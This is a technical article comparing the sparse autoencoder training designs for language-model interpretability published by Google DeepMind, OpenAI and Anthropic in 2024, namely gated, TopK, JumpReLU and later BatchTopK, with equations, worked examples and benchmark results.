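# Gated, TopK and JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders: The 2024 Contest Between Interpretability Labs

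## Sparse autoencoders and the problem with the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes long vectors of numbers called activations. An SAE rewrites one such vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction has a meaning a person can recognise. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Between April and August 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published rival work on how to train SAEs. Google DeepMind proposed two new designs, the gated and the JumpReLU SAE, and OpenAI proposed a third, TopK. Anthropic refined the design it had published in October 2023 and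 applied it to a commercial model. All three new designs address a defect in the 2023 design, whose method of enforcing sparsity also distorts the numbers it produces.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Looking for meaning in a network's individual neurons mostly fails. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

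The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a layer with n dimensions represents far more than n concepts by giving each concept its own direction instead of its own neuron. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, so the directions overlap and the concepts interfere. The interference is tolerable because concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any given token. *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, a forum summary of work done in parallel with Anthropic's, therefore proposes looking for a set of directions such that every activation is a combination of just a few of them.

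Superposition is still a hypothesis, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes it as one. The case for SAEs does not depend on it, though. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation does not fit the hypothesis.

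### The 2023 design

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind modern language models. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Papers on SAEs commonly use "feature" where the more precise term is "latent", meaning one hidden unit of the SAE together with its direction in activation space. The number of latents is the SAE's width.

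The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of latent activations, and the decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per latent. Multiplying the input by W_enc and adding the bias gives each latent's pre-activation. ReLU then keeps the positive pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. A latent is active if the result, its activation, is positive. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, and then adds the offset b_dec.

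Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latent activations times a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. What one would really like to penalise is the number of active latents, but a count jumps from zero to one when a latent switches on and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent gets no guidance from it. The L1 penalty slopes smoothly towards zero and serves as a substitute.

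### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. For example, an SAE with 30 active latents on one token and 50 on the next has an L0 of 40 over the two.

One way researchers measure fidelity is by the squared error between the original activation and the SAE's output. If the activation is (3, 4) and the SAE outputs (3, 3), the squared error is 1. Activations differ in scale from model to model, so researchers often divide this error by the error they would get from always outputting the average activation. A normalised error of 0.1 then means that the SAE leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained.

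Loss recovered compares predictions instead. The researcher runs the language model with the SAE's output in place of the original activation and records how much worse it predicts the next token, on a scale where zeros in place of the activation count as 0% and a perfect reconstruction as 100%. Suppose the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.7 with the SAE. The SAE has added 0.7 of a possible 7.0, so it recovers 90%. (The choice of zeros as the baseline later drew criticism.)

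A dead latent no longer activates on any input. In practice, Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. An SAE with 1,000 latents, 300 of them dead, has a working dictionary of 700 but takes as much compute to train as if all 1,000 worked.

There is a tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity, and λ controls the balance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes, contains an example. Tom Conerly and four colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on a four-layer model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

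| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

These three points lie near the method's sparsity–fidelity frontier, the curve of the best fidelity it reaches at each L0. By the standard the labs adopted, a rival method is better if it recovers more than 90.4% at an L0 of about 33. Such comparisons need care, according to the same notes, because L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%.

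### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty was meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also penalizes how strongly they activate. As a result, the SAE systematically underestimates its latents' activations, a problem known as shrinkage.

One latent is enough to show it. Let its direction have length 1, and let the activation lie exactly 1 unit along that direction, so that f = 1 would reconstruct it perfectly. The loss is

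(1 − f)² + λf

and its derivative, −2(1 − f) + λ, is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the best value is therefore f = 0.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, while the perfect answer costs 1. Training settles on half the true value, and sparsity gains nothing in exchange, since one latent is active either way. If the target is a instead of 1, the same working gives a − λ/2, or zero once a drops below λ/2. In this toy case, then, the penalty takes a fixed amount off every activation. Strong ones barely suffer, weak ones lose a large share of their size, and the weakest vanish.

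Statisticians already knew about this effect. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trace it to a 1996 paper on the lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. To look for it in trained SAEs, they recorded which latents were active on each input, kept that selection fixed, and re-optimised only the sizes of the activations. In ReLU SAEs the activations grew on average, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them, and the reconstructions improved noticeably. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead computed how much an SAE's outputs had to be scaled up to get the best fit. They found that SAEs of the 2023 type produced outputs that were too small, and that the shortfall grew with λ.

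Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had already proposed a fix similar to scaling the activations back up after training. The DeepMind team doubted that this would be enough, because an SAE trained under the L1 penalty may also have learned worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix. To test this, they froze the directions of a trained SAE and relearned only the sizes of the activations. This removed the shrinkage but improved fidelity only a little. At least in the one-layer model they used, most of the damage came from what the SAE had learned under the penalty.

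### Decoder norms and the April 2024 update

The L1 penalty has another weakness, which is easier to fix. Training could shrink the penalty towards zero without making anything sparser, by scaling down the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. For example, if a latent's activation falls from 1 to 0.01 while its direction grows from length 1 to length 100, its contribution to the reconstruction and the L0 stay the same, but its penalty falls to a hundredth of what it was. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every column of the decoder at length 1.

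Anthropic's April update removed the constraint and changed the penalty instead. Each latent's activation now counts in proportion to the length of its direction:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i. Shrinking fᵢ and stretching dᵢ by the same factor leaves the product unchanged, so there is nothing to gain from it. Conerly and colleagues considered this the most important change to their recipe since 2023. They made many others: they scaled the activations so that a given λ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes, for example, and raised λ from zero over the first 5% of training. In their small models fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end, and they could drop resampling, the earlier practice of re-initialising dead latents during training.

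The update did not reduce shrinkage, because the new penalty still grows with the size of each latent's contribution. For a direction of length 1, the worked example gives the same result as before. In its notes, Anthropic lists shrinkage as an area for improvement and acknowledges that the team had worked only on lowering the training loss, which was not its ultimate goal.

### The L1 design on a production model

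The work described so far used fairly small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the updated L1 recipe to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The paper appeared on Anthropic's website on 21 May 2024 and on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026).

The team trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than the model's internal neuron layers, so training on it takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the network to hold the more abstract concepts. They also hoped to reduce cross-layer superposition, in which the network spreads one concept over several layers. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so it combines the pieces of a concept that those layers produce.

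Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs for "Scaling Monosemanticity", with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They decided how to allocate compute using scaling laws, a method from language-model training. They used training loss at λ = 5 as a proxy for quality and varied the number of latents and training steps. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law as compute grew, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train the largest SAE, and extrapolated a similar trend to choose learning rates.

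All three SAEs had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. Their clearest failure was dead latents, which made up about 2% of the smallest SAE, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. This left the largest with only about 12 million live latents out of 34 million. It was eight times as wide as the middle SAE but had only a little over four times as many live latents. The rate of under 1% from the April notes did not hold at this scale.

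One of the surviving latents was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE on text alone. To test whether the latent influenced the model's behaviour, they split each residual-stream vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, fixed the latent at ten times its highest observed value, and added the error back. Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent's direction affects the model's behaviour in the way its label suggests. The experiment doesn't measure how well the SAE reconstructs the vectors, because adding the error back makes up for whatever the SAE missed.

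The authors' own caveats go deeper than the dead latents.

- **Missing concepts.** Sonnet can list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with something like a billion live latents, and thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself.
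- **Shrinkage.** They believed that it significantly harmed their SAEs, whatever the width or compute.
- **No ground truth.** Reconstruction and sparsity were only proxies for interpretability, and they had no principled way to trade one against the other.

An experiment already supported the last worry. The group had tried replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which flattens for large activations. The proxy metrics improved, but the latents became harder to interpret, and the group did not know why.

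### Five releases in five months

- **25 April 2024:** Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announce the gated SAE on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers.
- **21 May 2024:** Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with L1-trained SAEs of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **6 June 2024:** Gao and colleagues at OpenAI publish the TopK SAE, with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.
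- **July 2024:** Google DeepMind publishes the JumpReLU SAE, in a paper by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), *Jumping Ahead*.
- **August 2024:** Google DeepMind releases an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*.

Each new design had to beat the previous ones on the same chart. OpenAI plotted TopK against the ReLU and gated designs in June, and DeepMind plotted JumpReLU against gated and TopK in July. Otherwise it was not much of a race, and researchers at different labs helped each other. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper, commented on DeepMind's April announcement. He and his coauthors thanked Trenton Bricken of Anthropic for feedback on a draft, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Chris Olah of Anthropic, among many others, for discussions. DeepMind credited Sam Marks, the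 lead author of a study of circuits built from SAE latents, with finding an error in a derivation in its gated paper, and thanked Anthropic's Tom Conerly for pointing out mistakes in an appendix to its JumpReLU paper. For the July comparison, DeepMind also retrained its gated SAEs with Anthropic's norm-weighted penalty, and found that it no longer needed resampling to prevent dead latents.

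## How the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs choose active latents

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active on a token and how strongly. In the 2023 design, a single number, the pre-activation, determines both. When releasing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that this architecture struggled to balance the two goals. All three 2024 designs separate the two decisions.

A toy model in the gated paper illustrates the conflict between detecting a concept and estimating its strength. In the model, a latent's direction represents a concept present on half of all tokens. When the concept is present, the activation's component along that direction averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, other overlapping directions produce noise around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU that starts at 0 estimates the strength correctly but is also active on half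 of the tokens without the concept. Starting it at 1 removes most of these false activations, but the ReLU then measures distance from 1, so a true strength of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but also doubles deviations from it, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. Avoiding both problems requires a cutoff at 1 with strength still measured from 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had not tested whether real latents behave like this, and offered the model only as an aid to intuition.

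TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, and JumpReLU keeps every pre-activation above a threshold θ. Neither changes the values it keeps.

| Activation function | Token A | Token B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-activations) | 2.0, 1.1, 0.3, −0.5 | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, −0.1 | – |
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 0.3, 0 | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 0 | 3 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.3 | 1.7, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0 | 2.5 |
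| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 1.4, 1.3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 0 | 2.5 |

Suppose the 0.3 on token A is noise. Lowering the ReLU's bias removes it but also subtracts 0.3 from every other activation. JumpReLU removes the noise without changing the other activations. TopK also preserves the sizes of the activations it keeps, but because it ranks activations within each token, it drops the 1.2 on token B while keeping a weaker 1.1 on token A.

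### The gated encoder

The gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent:

π_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

π_mag = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

If π_gate is positive, the latent's activation is ReLU(π_mag). Otherwise it is zero, whatever the value of π_mag.

Two separate encoder matrices would make the SAE 50% larger, so DeepMind tied them. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, exp(r_mag). The gate and the magnitude path therefore share a direction for each latent and differ only in scale and bias, which adds two extra parameters per latent. An untied version that the team trained on a one-layer model had slightly worse fidelity.

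Training the gate takes more ingenuity. The gate's output is either 0 or 1, so its slope is zero and gradient descent cannot learn from it. The loss therefore works with the positive part of the gate's pre-activation, g = ReLU(π_gate):

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖g‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(g)‖²

The loss has three terms. The first is the squared error of the SAE's actual output, and the second is the L1 penalty, which now applies to the gate. On its own, this penalty would close every gate, so the third term passes g through the decoder and measures the error in reconstructing the activation. A latent's gate can reduce this error only by being positive when the latent's direction is useful. The penalty still shrinks the values in g, but this does little harm because the SAE's output takes its magnitudes from π_mag.

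"Frozen" means that the last term's gradients cannot change the copy of the decoder it uses. Without the freeze, the decoder would partly adapt to the shrunken values in g, and the team found that removing the freeze reduced fidelity. The July version of the gated SAE, which used Anthropic's norm-weighted penalty, had no freeze and performed about as well as the original. Because the decoder runs twice, each training step needs about 50% more compute. Total training time usually increases much less, since much of it is spent generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

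Tied weights have another consequence: the gate is equivalent to a threshold. Write u for the product of a latent's row of W_gate with x − b_dec. The gate opens when u > −b_gate. Multiplying both sides by exp(r_mag) and adding b_mag turns this into

π_mag > b_mag − exp(r_mag)·b_gate

The gate opens when π_mag exceeds θ = b_mag − exp(r_mag)·b_gate. This threshold does not depend on the token, so a gated latent is a JumpReLU latent with threshold θ. If exp(r_mag) = 2, b_gate = −1 and b_mag = −0.5, then θ = 1.5. An input with u = 1.2 opens the gate and gives an activation of 1.9. With u = 0.9, π_mag is 1.3, so the gate stays shut, although an ordinary ReLU would have been active. If θ is negative, the latent is an ordinary ReLU latent. Finished gated and JumpReLU encoders can therefore compute nearly the same functions, and the two designs differ mainly in how they are trained.

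### TopK

Gao and colleagues used a more direct method, TopK, which they adapted from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The encoder computes its pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The main training loss is the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher sets L0 by choosing k, so there is no λ to tune. There is also no penalty on activation size, which would cause shrinkage.

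The OpenAI team also left out the encoder bias b_enc, which did not affect the final error. They note that without it, TopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token so that exactly k latents pass. In the example, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.1 for token A and between 1.2 and 1.3 for token B.

The weakness of this scheme is dead latents. The squared error depends only on the k selected latents, so a latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from it and cannot improve. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's tests.

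Two measures fixed most of this. One is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same direction that it adds to the output. The two matrices are free to drift apart afterwards. Anthropic's April 2024 notes describe the same initialisation. The other measure is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn from. It works as follows:

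1. Flag the dead latents, typically by the same 10-million-token rule that Anthropic used.
2. Compute the error that the live latents leave behind, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decode them into an estimate ê of that error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

Dead latents thus learn to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE misses, until some become useful enough to enter the top k. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's largest SAE were dead.

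TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, k, whether the token is a full stop in a simple sentence or a technical term in a dense one. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably not optimal and would have preferred to fix the average number per token. They also found that a TopK SAE overfits to its k. If it is trained with one k and then allowed more active latents at test time, reconstruction improves briefly as the number rises, then gets substantially worse. Adding a second loss term, computed with 4k latents and given a weight of one eighth, fixed this but slightly worsened reconstruction at k.

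### JumpReLU

DeepMind's July design goes back to a single encoder and replaces the ReLU with

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each latent has its own positive threshold. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents on the token, the very quantity for which the L1 penalty was a substitute. Every active latent now costs λ, whether it is weak or strong.

In the earlier shrinkage example, a single latent has length 1 and true value a. Keeping it at full strength adds λ to the loss, while dropping it adds a². The best threshold is therefore √λ, and any activation above it keeps its full size. With λ = 0.25, this gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table. The L1 penalty reduced the same latent's activation by λ/2 at every strength.

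The threshold θ is difficult to learn. Suppose a latent's pre-activation on a token is 0.8. Whether θ is 0.50 or 0.51, the latent's activation is 0.8 and the loss is the same. The loss jumps when θ passes 0.8, but its slope with respect to θ is zero everywhere else, so ordinary gradient descent would never move θ.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the loss averaged over all tokens does have a useful slope. Suppose that on 0.2% of tokens the latent's pre-activation lies between 0.50 and 0.51. Raising θ from 0.50 to 0.51 switches the latent off on exactly those tokens. The average L0 falls by 0.002, and the average squared error changes by 0.002 times whatever the latent was contributing there. Half the step would affect about half as many tokens. The jumps of individual tokens blur into a smooth curve, whose slope is

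dE[L]/dθ = (E[I | z = θ] − λ) · p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which is 0.2 per unit in this example, and I is the increase in squared error when the latent switches off. It equals 2θ d·(x − x̂), where d is the latent's direction and a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active in x̂. If borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ on average, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold. If they reduce it by more, gradient descent lowers the threshold. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals λ.

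Training software works token by token, though, and computes a slope of zero for each. DeepMind's way round this is a straight-through estimator, an old trick for training through a step. The program uses the true function to compute the output and swaps in an artificial slope when it computes gradients. For the step function that counts active latents, the artificial slope with respect to θ is

−(1/ε) · K((z − θ)/ε)

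and for JumpReLU itself it is θ times that. K is a kernel, a bump centred on zero. DeepMind used a rectangle, which equals 1 if z is within ε/2 of θ and 0 otherwise, so only tokens in this narrow window affect the threshold. Averaged over a batch of N tokens, the resulting gradient is the sum of I − λ over the tokens in the window, divided by Nε. This is a standard way of estimating the exact slope from a sample, known as kernel density estimation.

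For example, suppose ε is 0.02 and 4 tokens in a batch of 1,000 fall in the window. If switching the latent off on those four would raise the squared error by 0.15 on average, and λ is 0.25, the estimated slope is 4 × (0.15 − 0.25) / (1,000 × 0.02) = −0.02, so training raises the threshold. A narrower window would catch fewer tokens and make the estimate noisier, while a wider one would bias it by including tokens that are not borderline. DeepMind settled on ε = 0.001, for activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, and found that the shape of the kernel hardly mattered.

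In JumpReLU, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn from the squared error alone, much as in TopK. JumpReLU needs no auxiliary loss or sorting, and DeepMind saw few dead latents without any resampling. Its main inconvenience is that the penalty coefficient λ controls L0 only indirectly, so hitting a chosen sparsity can take several training runs. To fix this, the JumpReLU paper suggests penalizing the squared relative gap between L0 and a target.

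### ProLU and the earlier history of the threshold

Kishore Konda and colleagues used a fixed-threshold version of the JumpReLU activation function, called TRec, in 2014. The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks. Glen Taggart brought the idea to SAEs in *ProLU*, a forum post published on 23 April 2024, two days before DeepMind announced the gated SAE. Someone at OpenAI replied that a team there had been working on very similar things.

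ProLU lets a pre-activation m through unchanged if both m and m + b are positive, so the threshold is −b. Taggart objected that, with a ReLU, a latent with a nonzero bias can reconstruct its concept perfectly at only one strength. Like DeepMind, Taggart had to invent a gradient for the threshold, and tried two. The one derived from a straight-through estimator has a slope of m on every token where the latent is active, so the strongest activations move the threshold most, even though a small change in the threshold cannot affect them. *ProLU* also kept the L1 penalty. Taggart found the gradient by experiment, worked out a justification afterwards and acknowledged not fully understanding why it worked. DeepMind's contribution in July was to derive the gradient from the loss it wanted to minimise.

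### BatchTopK

TopK fixes L0 exactly but gives every token the same number of latents, while JumpReLU lets the number vary by token but doesn't fix L0 exactly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) combines the advantages of both. Its SAE ranks the pre-activations of a whole batch together and keeps the largest n × k, where n is the number of tokens in the batch. Tokens then have k active latents on average, as Gao and colleagues had wanted, but individual tokens can have more or fewer. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the AuxK term.

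In the example, n = 2 and k = 2, so BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values: 2.0, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. This leaves token A with one active latent and token B with three. TopK would have kept the 1.1 on token A instead of the 1.2 on token B.

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents varied widely between tokens, from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that begins each text, which carries little information. Bussmann and colleagues also reported better reconstruction with their method than with TopK, but this advantage may not be general. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that the two methods reconstructed equally well on a Llama model at k = 32.

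With BatchTopK, a token's active latents depend on which other tokens share its batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that this is tolerable in training but not in use. After training, the SAE therefore switches to a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents, set to the smallest activation that survives in a batch, averaged over many batches. In the example batch, that activation is 1.2. If the only other batch gave 0.8, the threshold would be 1.0, and token A would keep the 1.1 activation that BatchTopK had dropped. A JumpReLU SAE, by contrast, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

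### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

Anthropic also moved to JumpReLU in its January 2025 research notes. It used DeepMind's straight-through estimator but applied the gradient to all of the SAE's parameters instead of only the thresholds. Taggart had similarly found that using the artificial gradient for the bias alone made ProLU significantly worse.

The sparsity penalty is also different. In place of the L0 count, Anthropic used

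λ Σᵢ tanh(4 fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

where fᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the size of a latent's contribution, as in the April 2024 penalty. A contribution of 0.1 costs 0.38λ and a contribution of 1 costs 0.999λ, so the penalty is close to a count for strong latents and puts almost no pressure on their size. The group's earlier tanh penalty had made latents harder to interpret. The notes do not explain why such a penalty was now acceptable, and the team said that it had not tested all of its choices extensively.

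Anthropic used two further methods to counter dead latents. The first is a small extra penalty on each inactive latent, which decreases as the latent's threshold is lowered. The second is to initialize the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on every input, then increase λ from zero over the whole of training so that the sparsity penalty gradually reduces that number.

The notes came without code or benchmarks, and most people ignored them, according to a later forum post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*. Most practitioners used BatchTopK, which the post calls much easier to train. However, some large public collections still use JumpReLU. Google DeepMind used it again for its Gemma 3 models, this time with a quadratic L0 penalty, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes another penalty,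 meant to stop latents from becoming active too often. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopted JumpReLU for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, citing its slight edge over the gated and TopK designs in earlier comparisons.

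## The labs' own comparisons of reconstruction, sparsity and readability

Each new design matched or outperformed the alternatives in its own lab's tests. The teams used different language models and controlled for different variables, so their results do not establish a single ranking.

| Test | Language model | Rivals | Held equal | Main fidelity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated, April 2024 | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | L1 | Training compute | Loss recovered |
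| TopK, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | L1, ProLU, gated | Width | Squared error, added prediction loss |
| JumpReLU, July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | Gated, TopK | Width and training tokens | Added prediction loss |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | A medium-sized internal model | Six variants, old and new | Width and training tokens | Squared error |

### Gated against the L1 baseline

Rajamanoharan and colleagues first trained SAEs on the neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer model, because this most closely matched Anthropic's 2023 experiment. They then used two larger models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, training SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers (the two kinds of layer in a transformer), at five depths in Pythia and four in Gemma. They gave the L1 baseline 50% more latents to match the gated SAE's higher training compute.

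The gated SAE had a better sparsity–fidelity frontier than the baseline at every site. At many sites, it used half as many active latents as the baseline to recover as much of the loss. Some curves were jagged, with fidelity falling as L0 rose. The team attributed this to training difficulties.

Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. A baseline SAE that kept its directions but relearned its activation sizes still fell well short of a gated SAE with the same width and an equivalent architecture. The rest of the gap must therefore come from better directions. Gao and colleagues similarly found that re-optimising the activations closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs.

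The L1 baseline may have been weaker than necessary. L1-trained SAEs tend to have many weak activations, which raise L0 and add little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conceded that a simple cutoff applied after training might remove these and narrow the gap. Gao and colleagues later found some support for this. Training a ReLU SAE with a low penalty and then applying a TopK or JumpReLU cutoff was sometimes more efficient than training it with a higher penalty.

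Tuning is another uncertainty. Conmy, one of the gated paper's two lead authors, said in a forum comment that the team had searched for the baseline's best learning rate on the one-layer model. For the larger models, they rescaled the baseline's loss, hoping that settings would carry over better, and adjusted the learning rate to match. The margins on Pythia and Gemma therefore depend partly on how well the tuning transferred.

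### TopK against ReLU, ProLU and gated SAEs

OpenAI compared the designs on the residual stream three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower squared error at a given L0 than ReLU or ProLU. Gao and colleagues call TopK "comparable" to the gated SAE in a caption, but rank TopK best overall in the text.

The likely explanation is that the overall ranking also includes the effect on the model's predictions. To test this effect, they replaced the original activations with the outputs of SAEs with 131,072 latents. At a given L0, TopK harmed the predictions less than any of the alternatives did, and its advantage was larger than on squared error. The evidence for TopK over gated therefore comes mainly from this prediction test, in one small model.

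TopK's advantage over ReLU was clearer. At an L0 of 128, adding latents reduced the error faster for TopK than for ReLU. The team had to interpolate the ReLU results because an L1 penalty cannot set L0 exactly.

### Scaling laws and the GPT-4 SAE

Anthropic had already studied how SAEs improve with compute. In the Transformer Circuits Thread (2024), Jack Lindsey and four colleagues scored SAEs for a four-layer transformer by a loss that combined reconstruction with sparsity. TopK fixes the sparsity in advance, so Gao and colleagues could track the squared error alone.

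Gao and colleagues found that the lowest error for a given compute budget followed a power law with a constant floor. Each doubling of compute cut the part of the error above the floor by about the same percentage, although the smallest SAEs did not fit the trend. They doubted that minimizing error for a given compute budget was a principled way to choose a width, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach and researchers use SAEs for their latents, not their reconstructions.

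They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of latents takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and each token takes about twice as much compute, so the total compute roughly triples. The trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no tokens to learn from.

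A formula fitted to the GPT-4 SAEs relates reconstruction error to width and k. With its published constants, doubling the number of latents removes about 11% of the reducible error at k = 32 and about 14% at k = 128. Normalised error levels off at about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128, so on this fit even a very wide TopK SAE would leave nearly a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggested that the activations may contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress, or other kinds of structure. They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error at a fixed k.

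OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. About 15 million of those latents were live, more than in Anthropic's largest SAE, which had twice as many latents in total. The two SAEs were trained on activations from different language models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that an SAE can be this large without a large share of its latents being dead.

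Loss recovered can overstate the quality of a reconstruction. The same SAE scored 98.2%, but with its output in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The metric's baseline replaces the whole residual stream with zeros, which damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. This matters less when comparing designs at the same site, because they share a baseline.

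OpenAI did not train gated or JumpReLU SAEs at this scale. It acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning, and that its 64-token text samples may have been too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### JumpReLU against gated and TopK

For the July comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs after three of the model's 42 layers. They trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens, by which point all had converged. They trained TopK with its AuxK loss and included both versions of the gated SAE. They left out ProLU because OpenAI had already found it worse than gated and TopK.

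The JumpReLU paper mainly measured how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's output replaced the original activation, without scaling that rise against the loss from zeroing the activation. At a given L0, JumpReLU was consistently more faithful than gated SAEs, even though the gated SAEs used more compute per training step because the designs had equal widths this time. JumpReLU was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better.

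The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because it takes less compute to train. All the published results came from a single language model, though the team reported very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models.

### Very frequent latents

A latent that is active on a large share of tokens fits poorly with the idea that each latent stands for a specific concept. Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic drew attention to such latents in June 2024, when they compared TopK and gated SAEs with Anthropic's standard ones. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, they found that TopK SAEs produced more high-frequency latents than gated SAEs, and that these latents tended to be less interpretable when L0 was high. Otherwise the two designs were similarly interpretable. Anthropic asked readers to treat the results in that month's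 notes like preliminary experiments described by a colleague at a lab meeting.

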